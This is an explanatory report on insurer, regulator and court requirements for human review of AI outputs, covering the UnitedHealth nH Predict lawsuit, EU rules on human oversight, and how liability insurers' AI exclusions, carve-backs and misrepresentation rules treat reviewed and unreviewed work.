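# Insurer and regulator requirements for human review of AI outputs

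## What does it mean to require human review of an AI output?

Human review of an AI output means that a person examines the output and can accept, change or reject it. The output may be a draft court filing, a reading of a scan, a credit score or a recommendation to stop paying for someone's care. Legislatures, regulators, courts, professional bodies and insurers increasingly require such review or give some advantage to those who do it. They call it human oversight, human intervention, editorial control or sign-off, and these terms do not always mean the same thing. In this report, "reviewer" means the person who examines the output, whatever title a particular rule uses.

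### One refusal of care, four kinds of review

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, fractured a leg and an ankle in the spring of 2022. An affiliate of UnitedHealth Group insured him under Medicare Advantage, the private version of the US public health insurance for older people. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, the insurer stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The lawsuit that followed concerns nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. The tool estimates how many days of care a new patient should need by comparing the patient with a database of about six million others.

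The parties dispute who made the decision. In the *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a joint court filing, the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth forced its nurses and physicians to follow the tool's figure precisely. UnitedHealth replies that physician medical directors, not AI, made the decisions. National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer’s Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether it was meant to replace physicians' decisions. The dispute was still open in September 2026, when UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denied most of the allegations but admitted that the company had not covered the services Mr Lokken received after the denial.

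A rule that "a human must review" the tool's estimate could have meant four different things for Mr Lokken.

Human review could have meant approval before the output took effect. The insurer could not send a notice ending coverage until a physician had read the medical record, compared it with the AI's estimate and made a decision. This is the most expensive arrangement because someone has to read every patient's record.

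A requirement for human review could mean that a person supervises the system while it runs. Notices would go out by default, but the person monitoring them could override a single decision or halt the whole system. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, includes this kind of supervision in a self-assessment list for those institutions, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). One item is a formal power for operators to "stop the line" when they suspect a systemic fault, without risk of reprisal.

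Reconsideration after a complaint starts only when the affected person objects. UnitedHealth confirms that Mr Lokken's side filed appeals. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), shows how often refusals are appealed. It covers requests for prior authorization, which is a health insurer's decision, before treatment, on whether it will pay. The requests were for admission to skilled nursing facilities, and 19 insurers handled them in June 2024. The insurers refused 12 percent of the requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18 percent of the refusals, and the insurers reversed themselves in 95 percent of those appeals (97 percent where naviHealth had issued the refusal). Out of 1,000 requests, then, about 120 were refused, about 21 of those refusals were overturned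 on appeal, and about 98 stood because nobody appealed.

HHS OIG counted requests for admission, not decisions to end a stay already under way, and did not examine whether AI played a part. A 95 percent reversal rate also does not mean that 95 percent of all refusals were wrong, since people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. Similarly, the "90 percent error rate" that press and social media posts attach to nH Predict is the plaintiffs' figure for the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed.

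An auditor can check a sample of past decisions, including those nobody complained about. The EDPS gives 10 percent of the logs as an example and wants the sample to contain both positive and negative outcomes. Appeals bring only refusals to light, since a patient whose care the insurer wrongly approved has no reason to complain. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, a paper on the vocabulary of human involvement, Baum and Laux (2026) point out that delayed review acts on the system's future behavior, for instance through new settings or retraining, but does not prevent the decision under review. If a firm holds its decisions back until someone has checked the batch, however, the reviewer can still stop each of them. Baum and Laux count this as real-time review with a delay, because they classify reviews by whether the output has already taken effect.

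A single law can contain all four. The European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024 protects people who work through digital labor platforms, such as delivery and ride-hailing apps. Under the directive:

- a human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account (Article 10(5));
- platforms must employ enough overseers with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so (Article 10(2));
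- a worker can ask for review of a decision and must receive a reasoned written reply within two weeks (Article 11(2));
- platforms must evaluate the effects of individual automated decisions at least every two years (Article 10(1)).

The periodic evaluation is broader than a sample of logs, but both cover decisions already made. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to Ius Laboris' *EU Platform Work Directive*.

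### In the loop, on the loop, and automation bias

Engineers and lawyers usually call the first two arrangements *human in the loop* and *human on the loop*. With a human in the loop, no output takes effect until a person has acted on it. For example, a car changes lanes only after the driver confirms. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. For example, a car picks its own route unless the driver overrides it. Both examples come from Baum and Laux, who compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

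A practical way to tell whether a reviewer is in the loop or on the loop is to ask what happens if the reviewer does nothing. Suppose a nurse sees a proposed refusal of care on a screen. The nurse is in the loop if the refusal can't go out without the nurse's approval, and on the loop if it goes out after an hour unless the nurse objects. The screen may look the same in both cases, but if the nurse neglects the queue, decisions are delayed in the first case and every error goes through in the second.

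The terms come from different fields, which explains some of the confusion. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "human in the loop" to aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm; to autonomous weapons, where the person authorizes consequential actions; and to machine learning, where people's responses help train the model. Only the first two uses relate closely to review in the sense used here. Some writers add a *human over the loop*, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines as someone who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. That role overlaps with sampling.

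None of these labels indicates how carefully a person reviews the output. Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as "in the loop" no matter how routine it has become, so someone who clicks "approve" on every case without reading it is still in the loop, despite adding nothing. They argue that a well-prepared supervisor "on the loop" may protect people better than such a reviewer.

One cause of rubber-stamping is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. For example, a radiologist might adopt an AI tool's mistaken rating of a mammogram they would have read correctly alone. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) says that if operators accept an output mainly because a system produced it, the process is in effect automated, even though a person made the final choice. It presents this as a practical point,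 not as a legal interpretation.

Automation bias differs from pressure to agree with the algorithm, though the two leave similar records. HEALTH CARE un-covered cites internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the days the algorithm projected; staff who missed the target risked discipline. An employee who follows the projection to avoid punishment may know it is wrong. Training can make reviewers more skeptical of a machine, but it does little for reviewers who could be punished for disagreeing with it. EDPS accordingly lists the authority to override separately from training on bias.

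### Duty, condition and remedy

The legal role of review also varies, and with it the consequence of leaving it out.

Human review can be a duty in itself, whether or not the AI's output is correct. A platform that lets software close a courier's account breaches the Platform Work Directive even if the courier deserved to lose it, because the directive requires a human to make that decision. The duty can also come from a contract. In the Lokken case against UnitedHealth, the court had dismissed five of the seven claims by September 2025, and the two that survived rest on contract law. UnitedHealth's plan documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the remaining question is whether they did.

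Review can instead be a condition for exemption from another duty. Under Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act, anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must label it as AI-generated. The label is unnecessary if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. The article therefore allows a newspaper to publish an unreviewed AI summary of a council decision on its website, as long as the summary is labelled.

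The European Commission (2026) explained how to qualify for this exemption in its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems*, published on 20 July 2026, before the duty began to apply on 2 August. The guidelines do not bind courts, but they define human review in unusual detail. It means a deliberate examination of the substance of the text by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement of the subject, and it must at least include checking the facts. Spell-checking, automated review, quick approval without engagement with the content, and the mere existence of an editorial policy do not qualify. The exemption lapses if an AI system substantively alters the text after the review. This definition was written for one labeling rule and does not necessarily apply to other laws that mention human review.

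Finally, review can be a remedy for the person affected. Under the directive, a courier has the right to ask for reconsideration, and the platform must answer, correct a decision that infringed the courier's rights, and pay compensation where correction is impossible. A remedy costs a firm little when few people use it. It also requires the injured person to start the process, and someone in Mr Lokken's situation may be elderly, ill and facing a bill.

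### Who can enforce a demand for review

Regulators mainly enforce rules by fining firms, examining them or forbidding certain practices. Fines for breaching the AI Act's transparency duties can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). In an examination, a regulator obtains records and looks into how a firm makes decisions, as HHS OIG did with the 19 insurers, although an inspector general recommends changes and leaves the responsible agency to impose them. A ban is the most severe of the three for a firm whose operations depend on the banned system. Data protection authorities, which help enforce the Platform Work Directive, can order a company to stop processing personal data altogether.

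A liability insurance *policy* is a contract under which the insurer pays for certain losses in return for a premium. Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions (E&O) or professional indemnity, covers claims that a professional's mistake harmed a client. For example, a consultancy that drafts its reports with AI might apply for this insurance. During *underwriting*, when the insurer assesses the risk and decides whether to cover it, on what terms and at what price, the insurer may ask whether an employee checks each report before the client receives it. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the insurer may raise the premium or refuse cover. It may also attach an *endorsement*, a document that changes the terms of the policy. The endorsement may contain an *exclusion*, which removes a kind of loss from cover, such as claims arising from AI-generated content. The consultancy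 might then negotiate a *carve-back*, which restores part of the excluded cover, for example for reports that a qualified employee reviewed before delivery.

If a client sues over a false figure, the insurer can ask for proof of that review and refuse the claim if there is none. The consultancy is free to send out unchecked reports, but it bears the loss when one is wrong, and it may not discover this until the client has sued.

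Insurers can demand human review from the firms to which they sell liability cover, and regulators demand it from insurers that use AI on their own customers' claims. AI use is already widespread in health insurance. Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026) cites a 2024 survey by the US insurance commissioners' association in which 84 percent of 93 large health insurers used AI for some operational purpose. In the Lokken case, which concerns UnitedHealth's use of AI on its own customers' claims, the company told the court that it expected to pay any judgment through self-insurance, not through policies from outside carriers. If so, no liability insurer has an interest in how UnitedHealth's reviewers work, and pressure on the company has to come from courts and regulators.

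### Why anyone asks for it

The most obvious reason to require human review is that AI outputs can be wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight as a way to reduce risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate, including unfair outcomes that call for moral as well as factual judgment. Another reason is accountability. An organization should be able to explain its decisions, which is easier if one of its own people has considered the grounds for them.

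Dignity is harder to measure. The plaintiffs in the Lokken case object that the tool's estimate was based on other patients' data and not on the individual's circumstances. That objection would still have some force even if the estimates were accurate on average. The Platform Work Directive reflects a similar concern by requiring that workers have access to a contact person to discuss the facts and reasons behind a decision with.

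Another reason to require human review is to have someone to hold liable. For the labeling exemption, the Commission expects the publisher to make public the identity and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, so that readers know where to take complaints.

These aims do not always require the same kind of review. Checking a sample of outputs may reveal a pattern of errors, but it does not give a hearing to a patient who wants one. Requiring a signature on every file identifies someone to blame, even if that person read nothing. A post on Verfassungsblog (2025) warns that the human safeguards in EU technology law risk providing the appearance of oversight without its substance. Gaube and colleagues are more concerned that a badly designed scheme can make reviewers responsible for harm they have no real power to prevent.

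## How do liability insurers use human review in deciding what to cover?

Liability insurers consider human review mainly when a firm applies for cover and when it makes a claim. Review matters less in the policy wording, because many professional liability policies do not mention AI and the best-known AI exclusions remove cover whether or not a person checked the output.

### What underwriters ask at application

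The Lloyd's Market Association is the trade body for underwriters at Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers take on commercial risks. In a paper on errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, it listed questions that its members might put to firms using generative AI. They cover the purpose of the tools, the data that staff enter into them, disclosure to clients and billing. The question closest to human review is about staff training and "what procedures are in place to assess the outputs for accuracy and acceptability". The Association calls the list illustrative, so underwriters don't have to use it.

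Hopkins (2026), a lawyer at DAC Beachcroft, suggested a more direct question in *AI and Policy Wordings*, a presentation to the Association's Wordings Forum on 21 April 2026. "Who would be checking the output and what are their qualifications?" is the first in a list of suggested questions for the proposal form, the document in which a firm describes its business to an insurer.

An engineering consultancy could tell an underwriter that a chartered engineer checks every calculation before the client receives it and initials the file. The underwriter can use that answer to price the cover, and the firm can later prove it was true. The underwriter would learn very little if the firm said only that it reviews all AI output.

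Accounts differ on how much insurers ask about human review. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, of the law firm Slaughter and May, write that underwriters have begun to send questionnaires covering acceptable use policies, staff training and human-in-the-loop protocols. Sean Burke, a US broker interviewed for IA Magazine's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms*, says law firms should expect the question "How are you utilizing AI?" at renewal, but that it remains "largely a check-the-box inquiry". Both accounts may be right, since one comes from London and the other concerns US law firms.

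The Lloyd's Market Association also surveyed its members on how they see the risk. It issued 31 questions in April 2025 and had collected 144 responses by the end of the third quarter, 94 percent from underwriters. Respondents chose among 65 loss scenarios, but only four drew enough answers to analyze. In the professional indemnity scenario, AI produces wrong advice or service and a client loses money.

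Everyone who answered on that scenario thought that insured firms already used AI in this way, with 47 percent saying they did so in a few cases, 37 percent in some and 16 percent in most. Most respondents (89 percent) considered firms' existing risk management adequate. They were less sure about testing, with 56 percent thinking it very likely that firms tested their AI adequately and 33 percent saying they did not know. More than half (58 percent) thought a loss might reach the full policy limit, compared with 33 percent of responses across all scenarios.

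No scenario in the survey drew more than 19 responses, so 89 percent may mean 17 underwriters. The Association also gives two plausibility scores for the professional indemnity scenario, 2.82 and 2.73 out of 5, although both fall in the same band. More importantly, the survey measured underwriters' opinions, and the Association acknowledges that insurers are remote from their clients' use of AI and collect little data on it during underwriting. The published results cover testing and risk management in general and do not single out human review.

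The Association's commentary argues against asking for too much review. It compares reliance on AI with reliance on junior staff who prepare tax calculations or legal research, a risk that E&O insurers have long covered. It adds that firms cannot get the full benefit of AI if human supervisors must constantly oversee the output. An underwriter who takes this view will want to know which outputs a firm checks and why, and may accept leaving some unchecked.

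### Exclusions that apply to reviewed and unreviewed work alike

If a policy doesn't mention AI, the insurer generally treats an AI-related mistake like any other, which the insurance industry calls "silent AI" cover. Burke says the vast majority of US law firms' professional liability policies have no express AI exclusion. Under such a policy, a reviewer who misses a figure the AI invented has made an ordinary professional error.

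Insurers have started adding AI exclusions to policies that previously didn't mention AI. The most widely available exclusions come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk that writes standard policy language for US insurers. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the US insurance agents' association Big “I”, describes three optional endorsements with a January 2026 edition date. All three modify general liability insurance, which covers accidents and certain other harms to third parties.

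- CG 40 47 is the broadest. It removes cover for bodily injury and property damage (Coverage A) and for "personal and advertising injury" (Coverage B), a category that includes defamation and some copyright claims.
- CG 40 48 removes only Coverage B.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the part of the insurance that covers products and completed work, such as a building that a contractor has handed over.

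Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), form CG 40 48, excludes coverage for personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data and can create content or responses. The Insurance Services Office's form CG 35 08 uses the same definition and the same causal phrase. Neither form makes an exception for output that a person has reviewed. Verisk's summary of CG 40 47, reproduced in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), doesn't mention one either.

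US courts tend to read "arising out of" broadly. *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (Crawford, 2026) explains that they look for a causal connection and do not require AI to be the direct cause. A contractor who used AI for one cost estimate on an otherwise conventional job could therefore lose cover for a claim connected with that estimate, even if a surveyor had checked it.

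The ISO forms do not modify professional liability policies, for which individual insurers have written their own exclusions. The National Law Review reports that Hamilton Select Insurance has a professional liability endorsement excluding claims "in any way involving" the insured's actual or alleged use of generative AI. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes a clause with the same language that also excludes defense costs, so a firm with this wording would have to pay its own lawyers. Hamilton's exclusion is narrower than some others because it applies only to the insured's own use of generative AI. If a subcontractor used AI without the firm's knowledge, the firm could argue that the exclusion does not apply.

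### Berkley's "absolute" exclusion, clause by clause

The insurer Berkley went further with an endorsement that removes cover for any claim "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" a long list of matters. Berkley intends it for E&O policies and two kinds of management liability cover. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* prints the full text, and Hopkins showed Lloyd's underwriters nearly identical wording as a specimen.

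Suppose a consultancy uses AI to draft a flood-risk report. A qualified engineer reads every line before the client receives it but misses one wrong figure, and the client sues. The table applies each part of the exclusion to that firm.

| What the clause excludes | Why the engineer's review does not restore cover |
|---|---|
| Any actual or alleged use, development or deployment of AI, by anyone | The firm used AI to draft the report, and reading the draft does not undo that use. |
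| Generating or distributing content with AI | The report contains AI-generated text, and the firm sent it to the client. |
| Failing to detect content that a third party made with AI | If the wrong figure came from a subcontractor's AI tool, the engineer's failure to notice is itself a ground for exclusion. |
| Inadequate policies, procedures or training on AI | A client who blames the firm's checking procedure brings the claim within this clause. |
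| Breach of a duty concerning AI | A professional duty to check AI output is one such duty. |
| Products or services that incorporate AI | The consultancy's service incorporated AI. |
| Promises made by a chatbot | Approving the chatbot's script in advance makes no difference. |
| Statements about AI | A brochure promising that engineers check all AI work could give rise to an excluded claim. |
| Violations of laws regulating AI | These would include a law that requires human oversight. |
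| Demands to investigate, assess or monitor AI risks | A regulator's order to recheck old reports falls here. |

The opening clause would be enough to exclude the claim. The six items after it are examples, introduced by "including but not limited to", so a firm gains nothing by showing that none of them fits. Because the exclusion includes the word "alleged", a client's assertion that the firm used AI may bring the claim within it before anyone has established the facts.

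Berkley's definition of AI is also very wide, including any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Crawford gives the example of an email program that suggests a reply containing a crucial typo. Failing to proofread the reply is an ordinary human mistake, but an overbroad exclusion could still leave the loss uninsured.

### How many policies contain these exclusions

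US insurers generally file policy forms with state regulators. Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage counted 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by 31 July 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force. A form filed in many states presumably produces many records, so the count is a poor guide to how many insurers or policyholders are affected.

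Insurers also don't have to use a form that is in force. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the agents' association Big “I”, calls filings a "back-pocket tool" that underwriters apply case by case. It reports that insurers filed about 40 percent of generative AI exclusions for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a primary policy reaches its limit. State regulators rejected fewer than 1 percent, for reasons such as overly broad language and missing definitions.

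In late 2026, Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* still described the rollout of AI exclusions as limited. It warned policyholders to worry more about older exclusions, such as those for cyber incidents or data, which can also apply to AI.

### A reviewer's mistake or a system's failure

The Lloyd's Market Association suggested a compromise between leaving AI unmentioned in a policy and excluding it entirely. An underwriter might cover "human failure in not detecting the error" but not a problem with the firm's systems or software, which would generally belong under a cyber policy. Francis-Pike and colleagues restate this as if underwriters will refuse to cover system failures, but the Association offers the distinction only as an example of what an underwriter may be prepared to do.

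Under such a policy, the firm might have no cover without a human reviewer. If an accountant reads an AI-drafted tax opinion and overlooks a false statement, the firm can point to a human failure. If the software sends the opinion straight to the client, the insurer can call the loss a system failure. The firm might reply that a partner's decision to let the software send opinions unchecked was also a human failure. The Association does not say how an insurer should classify that decision.

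Other policies may not cover the software's share of the loss either. The National Law Review notes that insurers design cyber policies for data breaches and security failures, not isolated hallucinations (false content that a generative model presents as fact). The Lloyd's Market Association treats AI as software within the "Computer System" definition in its model cyber clauses, so an E&O policy with a broad cyber exclusion might exclude an AI failure without mentioning AI. The Association adds that such an exclusion may be ineffective where the computer system was only incidental to the professional service.

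A repeated error also raises the problem of *aggregation*, or whether several losses count as one claim. Suppose an AI tool misapplies a tax relief in 200 clients' returns, costing each client £20,000, or £4 million in total. The accounting firm's policy pays up to £1 million per claim, after the firm pays the first £25,000 of each. If the losses count as 200 claims, each is below £25,000 and the insurer pays nothing, but if they count as one claim, it pays £1 million.

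The result reverses with larger losses. If each client lost £100,000, the insurer would pay £75,000 on each of 200 separate claims, or £15 million in total, unless the policy also had an overall limit. It would still pay only £1 million if the losses counted as a single claim. Human review matters here because a firm whose accountants checked each return could argue that they made 200 separate mistakes, while the insurer could trace all of them to one fault in the tool. Whether the losses count as one claim or 200 depends on the aggregation clause, and the Association expects such decisions to be difficult.

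### Reports of cover restored for supervised use

Brokers and lawyers report that some insurers offer something like a carve-back for reviewed work, an exception to an AI exclusion under which cover would depend on whether a human reviewed the work. *AI-Assisted Design Work and E&O*, promotional material from the Texas insurance broker Risk Specialty Group carried by WBOC, calls a carve-back for supervised AI use the most common negotiated outcome for architects and engineers. The broker says the firm regains cover for tools used under human oversight, but the exclusion still applies to unsupervised or autonomous use.

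The broker quotes no policy wording and gives no number of cases. It also says that Berkley's exclusion names ChatGPT, Bard, Midjourney and DALL-E, but that list does not appear in Berkley's text. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, a post on the policyholders' lawyers' blog Policyholder Pulse, attributes the list to Hamilton. The claim about carve-backs may still be true, but the error is a reason not to rely on the broker for the details of any policy.

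Web searches turn up no filed wording that grants or restores cover only where a person reviewed the output. Such wording may exist in state filing databases, which the searches did not cover, or in unpublished, individually negotiated policies. Francis-Pike and colleagues mention endorsements that restore AI cover under "specific, well-defined conditions" but do not name the conditions. Analysts cited by Big “I” predict that insurers will offer both blanket exclusions and exclusions that still allow cover for "disclosed and auditable" AI use. The second kind would not necessarily require human review, because a firm could disclose its use of AI and keep complete logs without anyone reading the output.

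A workable carve-back (an exception to an exclusion) for supervised AI use would have to specify whether "human oversight" means approving each drawing, supervising the system or checking a sample, and whether a hurried approval counts. In most US states the insurer must prove that an exclusion applies, and the policyholder must then prove that an exception restores cover. A firm relying on the carve-back would therefore need records showing who reviewed the disputed output and when.

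### When a firm said it reviewed all output and did not

A firm's statements about human review can affect its cover even if the policy doesn't mention AI. Suppose a London engineering consultancy writes on its proposal form that a chartered engineer checks every AI-assisted calculation. Its engineers actually check these calculations only on large projects, but the office manager who completed the form did not know this. The firm pays a premium of £20,000. A client later wins £600,000 over a faulty design, and the insurer discovers that the statement was false.

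Under the UK's Insurance Act 2015, a business must make a fair presentation of the risk before the contract begins. The insurer has a remedy if it can show that it would otherwise have refused the policy or offered different terms. If the misstatement was neither deliberate nor reckless, and the insurer would have charged £40,000, it may reduce the payment in proportion to the premium:

£20,000 ÷ £40,000 = 50 percent

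50 percent × £600,000 = £300,000

The consultancy must pay the other £300,000 itself. The same reduction would apply to a claim unrelated to AI, because the insurer undercharged for the whole policy.

If the insurer would have added an AI exclusion, rather than just charging a higher premium, the Act treats the policy as if it contained that exclusion, and the consultancy might receive nothing for the faulty design. If the insurer would have refused to insure the firm, it may refuse all claims but must return the premium. If the firm misled the insurer deliberately or recklessly, the insurer may refuse all claims and keep the premium.

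In practice the insurer may find it hard to prove what it would have charged. The Lloyd's Market Association has remarked that underwriters collect little data on AI use, which suggests that many have no set difference in price between reviewed and unreviewed work. If the insurer could show only that it would have charged £21,000, it would still have to pay about 95 percent of the claim.

If the form was accurate when the firm signed it but the engineers stopped checking six months later, the firm did not misrepresent anything, so the insurer would need to rely on a policy term that required continued review. Even then, section 11 of the Act may protect the firm. An insurer generally cannot rely on a breach of a risk-reducing term if the firm shows that the breach could not have increased the risk of the loss that occurred, in the circumstances in which it occurred. For example, failing to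 check a calculation for a bridge would not normally defeat a claim about a warehouse.

For solicitors in England and Wales, however, the regulator's minimum insurance terms prevent the insurer from avoiding the compulsory cover because of misrepresentation, so that clients do not lose their compensation. The insurer may instead seek reimbursement from the people responsible.

US law more often produces an all-or-nothing result. An insurer that relied on a material misstatement in an application may seek *rescission*, which cancels the policy from the beginning, usually with a refund of the premium. State laws differ on whether the insurer must prove that the applicant intended to deceive. In Illinois, a false statement in a written application can justify rescission even without that intent if it materially affected the insurer's decision to accept the risk.

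*Travelers v. International Control Services*, a federal case filed in Illinois in July 2022, shows how a company can lose coverage over what it said about a security control. The electronics manufacturer had stated in its cyber insurance application that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. After a ransomware attack, Travelers alleged that the company used it only for its firewall and not for its servers. The parties agreed to rescind the policy in August 2022. Because they settled, no judge ruled on the merits, so the case is an example of how insurers behave but doesn't set a binding legal precedent.

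A statement about human review carries a similar risk. The National Law Review warns that an inaccurate description of AI use could give an insurer an argument for rescinding the policy after a serious claim. Review is harder to verify than authentication, which a technician can confirm from a system's settings, but time stamps may show that a reviewer approved a 60-page report within seconds of opening it. A promise to review "all" output is especially risky because one unread document makes it false.

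### Is unreviewed output a "professional service"?

Professional liability policies cover "professional services", and an insurer could argue that someone who passed on an AI tool's answer unread did not provide one. Some insurers may therefore refuse a claim over unreviewed output without relying on an exclusion or a misstatement. ALPS Insurance's *Insurance Coverage Issues for Lawyers in the Era of Generative AI* makes this argument, which carries some weight because ALPS insures lawyers against malpractice claims. According to ALPS, a lawyer who cannot show reasonable care in using the tool might have no cover. It adds that deliberately accepting the output blindly might also trigger the policy's exclusion for intentional acts.

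Crawford, who writes for policyholders, expects insurers to raise the same point, and Burke believes they would raise it against a lawyer whose brief cited six fictitious cases. None of the three cites a court decision that accepts the point.

The argument is doubtful for good reasons. The client hired a lawyer to prepare and file a brief, and the lawyer did so, however badly. Failing to check is a typical form of negligence, which is what the insurance is meant to cover. Few people would say that a lawyer who files a trainee's memo without reading it has stopped practicing law. The Lloyd's Market Association itself cites a case in which an English judge described the unverified use of AI-invented cases as negligent, as an example of how such reliance could lead to an E&O claim.

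The intentional-acts argument has a similar weakness. The lawyer may have chosen not to read the output but had no intention of misleading anyone or harming the client. Whether that choice counts as intentional depends on the exclusion, and many such exclusions are aimed at dishonest or knowingly wrongful conduct.

The insurer has a better case for denying coverage when no professional was involved. ALPS Insurance gives the example of a law firm that offers a chatbot or a form generator directly to the public. If the tool makes legal judgments without a lawyer's oversight, the insurer can argue that no lawyer provided a service. It may also argue that the firm enabled the unauthorized practice of law, which such policies typically exclude. Chubb's *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI* advises buyers to check whether an AI-generated error falls within their policy's definition of professional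 services. A definition that expressly included services delivered through software would avoid much of the dispute.

### The AI medical scribe

An example from the National Law Review combines these problems. An AI scribe, a tool that generates clinical notes from the audio of a consultation, adds an important made-up detail to a note. The physician does not notice, and the patient dies after a misdiagnosis.

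If the physician read the note and missed a detail the AI made up, the National Law Review considers this an ordinary malpractice claim that the professional liability policy should cover. It is less certain about coverage when a note automatically fills in a prescription or triggers a triage decision in an emergency department, because no direct human error causes the harm. A physician who signs the note without reading it falls between these cases, because the physician was clearly careless but the insurer could still argue that no professional service was provided.

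The table compares how three kinds of professional liability wording might apply.

| What the physician did | Policy silent on AI | Hamilton's exclusion | Berkley's exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the note and missed the error | Probably covered | Probably excluded | Excluded on its terms |
| Signed the note unread | Probably covered, with more room for dispute | Probably excluded | Excluded on its terms |
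| Took no part, because the note triggered a prescription automatically | Uncertain | Probably excluded | Excluded on its terms |

Careful reading improves the physician's position only where the policy is silent on AI. Policyholder Pulse reports that Hamilton's definition covers systems that respond to user prompts, so a physician might try to avoid the exclusion by arguing that a scribe listening in the background receives no prompt. That argument depends on the tool's design, so the physician's diligence doesn't affect it.

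Other policies offer limited help. The clinic's general liability policy normally excludes professional services, and an ISO endorsement may also exclude the claim. A cyber policy might pay if its wording is unusually broad. The scribe's vendor may have E&O insurance, but its contract with the clinic may cap what the clinic can recover.

### The dispute over broad exclusions

Insurers exclude AI as a whole mainly because one fault can produce many losses at once. A faulty model may mislead thousands of accountants in the same week, whereas a careless accountant harms only their own clients. Chubb lists speed, scale and opacity among the features that make AI losses more severe and more closely correlated. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* reports that insurers also find such losses difficult to model. The National Law Review explains that without exclusions, insurers would have to provide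 cover they had not charged for or turn away businesses that use AI.

Human review only partly addresses this concern. Reviewers in different firms may catch different errors, which would spread the losses out. But a false statement plausible enough to deceive one qualified reader may deceive most others.

Brokers and policyholders' lawyers reply that broad exclusions remove cover for much more than the catastrophic cases. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October 2026 of "real confusion and uncertainty" and said there had been very few claims so far. Nick Studer, head of Marsh's risk business, argued that where AI merely changes an existing risk, nobody will be able to separate its contribution from the other causes of a loss. Bloomberg Government gives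 the example of an insurer denying a claim over professional services because the firm had used AI in its marketing materials.

Policyholder Pulse adds that courts interpret exclusions narrowly and may refuse to let one "swallow" the cover that the policy promises. If a lawsuit combines AI-related and other allegations, a US insurer with a duty to defend may have to defend all of it. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), from the UK law firm Stewarts, similarly advises businesses to resist blanket exclusions that apply wherever AI played any part in causing a loss. These critics have an interest in the outcome, as brokers sell cover and the law firms represent policyholders. Their objection to the drafting is still persuasive, because an insurer worried about thousands of simultaneous claims could cap the total it pays for them without excluding a claim over a single figure that an engineer overlooked.

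### How far review is an underwriting criterion in late 2026

In *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* (Andrews), the insurance educator Panos Leledakis reports that some insurers look for a human in the loop when firms use AI to communicate with clients. However, Leledakis could not confirm that AI governance was yet "a standardized or decisive underwriting criterion".

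New AI-specific products do not necessarily require human review either. Business Insurance's *Counterpart offering expanded AI coverage* reports that Counterpart, which underwrites on behalf of other insurers, evaluates governance, compliance and responsible AI use from more than 2,000 data points. The article mentions no requirement that a person check each output. Testudo, a specialist in generative AI cover, planned to sell its policy without what the Big "I" calls invasive, time-consuming audits. Some insurance for AI agents relies on certification under the AIUC-1 standard.

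For most firms, then, underwriters may ask about human review and brokers may use it in negotiations. Burke predicted that within 12 to 18 months, law firms without documented protocols would lose access to the most competitive terms, but gave no figure for the difference in premium. Insurers have little basis for setting that difference until they have enough claims to compare reviewed with unreviewed work.

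## Who must check AI-written legal and medical work?

Lawyers who sign court filings and clinicians who sign patient notes are responsible for everything in them, even if AI wrote every word. These duties long predate generative AI, but since 2023 courts and legislatures have added rules specific to AI. Some require a person to verify the output, while others waive a separate requirement if a person has verified it.

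### What a lawyer's signature certifies

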